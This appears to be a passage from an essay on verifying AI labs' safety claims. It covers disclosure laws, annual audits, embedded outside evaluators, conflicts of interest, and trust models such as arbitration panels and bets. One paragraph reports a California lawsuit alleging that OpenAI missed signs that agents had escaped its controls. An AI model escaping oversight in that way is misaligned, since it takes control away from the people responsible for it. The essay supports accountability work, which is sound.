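The State of AI Report already keeps something close to this log, but for its own forecasts rather than the labs'. Each forecast names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the authors never edit the wording after publication, which removes the obstacle of claims changing in the retelling. But the authors grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". Five of their 13 partial hits come from the latest year's ten forecasts, which score 20 percent if only full hits count and 45 percent if partial hits get half credit. An outside judge would make the most difference there.

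The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that redacts a document required by the law must give its reasons, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

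As with Anthropic's stock-market filing, the threat of penalties gives readers more reason to believe the statements the law covers. The rule on redactions also preserves evidence for later checks. But most benchmark scores and productivity figures don't concern catastrophic risk, and a company can avoid liability by saying less about danger.

A court may judge some of OpenAI's safety claims under older laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*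 (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. Unlike evaluators, a court can order a company to produce records, but this may take a long time. The state says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Until a court rules, these are allegations, and nobody should count them as part of OpenAI's track record.

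Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028, to check whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) notes that New York required only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply.

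These audits could settle whether developers keep promises that outsiders can't check today, such as promises to protect model weights. But the developer writes the framework and hires the auditor, and a vague framework is easy to follow. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes an industry group's objection that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair when frameworks are vague, and developers could answer it by writing clearer tests into theirs.

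Anthropic is working on the narrower problem that users can't tell which model produced an answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a particular model and then supplies a cryptographic proof that each response came from it. With such proofs, LMArena could have checked whether the highly rated Llama 4 model was the one Meta released. The proofs wouldn't show whether a lab chose a fair test or reported all its attempts.

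### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could remove a bigger obstacle, because they can see the internal records behind claims such as the 26 percent figure. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, but by late November the two labs had done so on very different terms.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

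Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

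Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the four-month project. The right also helps readers, who can treat a refusal as evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

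People already disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators but argues that they fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A logged version of the pledge would have listed what employee-like access includes, such as internal messages and unsupervised interviews, and the date by which evaluators would have it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR would come much closer to meeting those terms than OpenAI's current agreements.

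### When a reader distrusts the judge

Readers sometimes have good reason to distrust evaluators as well as labs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR disclosed that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the labs. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release, although by the evaluators' own standard such work often needs at least 20. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves the individual members of the teams that assess it.

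Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, also runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself says an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners.

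Distrust of this kind can be put into numbers. Suppose true claims always pass, an independent judge catches 90 percent of false ones, and a captured judge passes everything. If a reader gives probability t to the judge being independent, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

1/(1 − 0.9t)

A passing verdict has a likelihood ratio of 6.9 for a deferrer who puts the chance that the judge is independent (t) at 0.95, but only 1.4 for a skeptic who puts it at 0.3. Passing verdicts from two more judges would raise the skeptic's ratio to 2.6 if he thinks each judge's independence is unrelated to the others'. If he thinks the lab has captured either all three or none, the ratio stays at 1.4. A failing verdict should persuade him whatever he thinks of the judge, because a captured judge would never give one. So METR's criticisms of Anthropic should count for more with skeptics than its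 confirmations.

One remedy is to choose judges jointly, as in commercial arbitration, where each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. The skeptic can't easily dismiss a verdict if his own nominee upholds the claim, and the deferrer can insist on a nominee she considers competent. Such a panel could start grading forecasts and public promises immediately. It couldn't check internal figures without the labs' consent or a legal right of access, because the labs now decide who sees them.

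Machine-checked proofs require much less trust in people. Anyone who doubts the Lean certificate for the Riemann Hypothesis can run a proof checker, and anyone who distrusts that checker can use another. People must still check the formal statement itself. This method also works only for claims that someone can state formally, such as a theorem or the identity of the model that gave an answer. Nobody can yet formally state the claim that "Claude leads 26 percent of research".

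Bets work for a wider range of claims. Suppose the deferrer thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to hold and the skeptic thinks 30 percent. If the deferrer pays the skeptic $55 for a contract that pays $100 if the claim holds, each expects to gain $25 on average. Both have a reason to read the test carefully, and the loser will find it harder to say later that they were almost right.

A bet still needs a judge to settle it, but it can show whether a skeptic distrusts the lab or the judge. If he thinks the lab's claim has a 30 percent chance of being true and the judge would pass a false claim half the time, he expects a pass with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. He should then refuse to sell a contract for $55 that pays $100 if the claim passes. If he would sell it at that price under a different judge, he refused because of the first judge, not because of his opinion of the lab.

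The two readers can rely on a judge who sometimes makes mistakes, as long as they roughly agree on how often. Each should therefore name acceptable judges before seeing any verdicts. A track record, however well kept, is no use to a reader who can't name an acceptable judge for any kind of claim.
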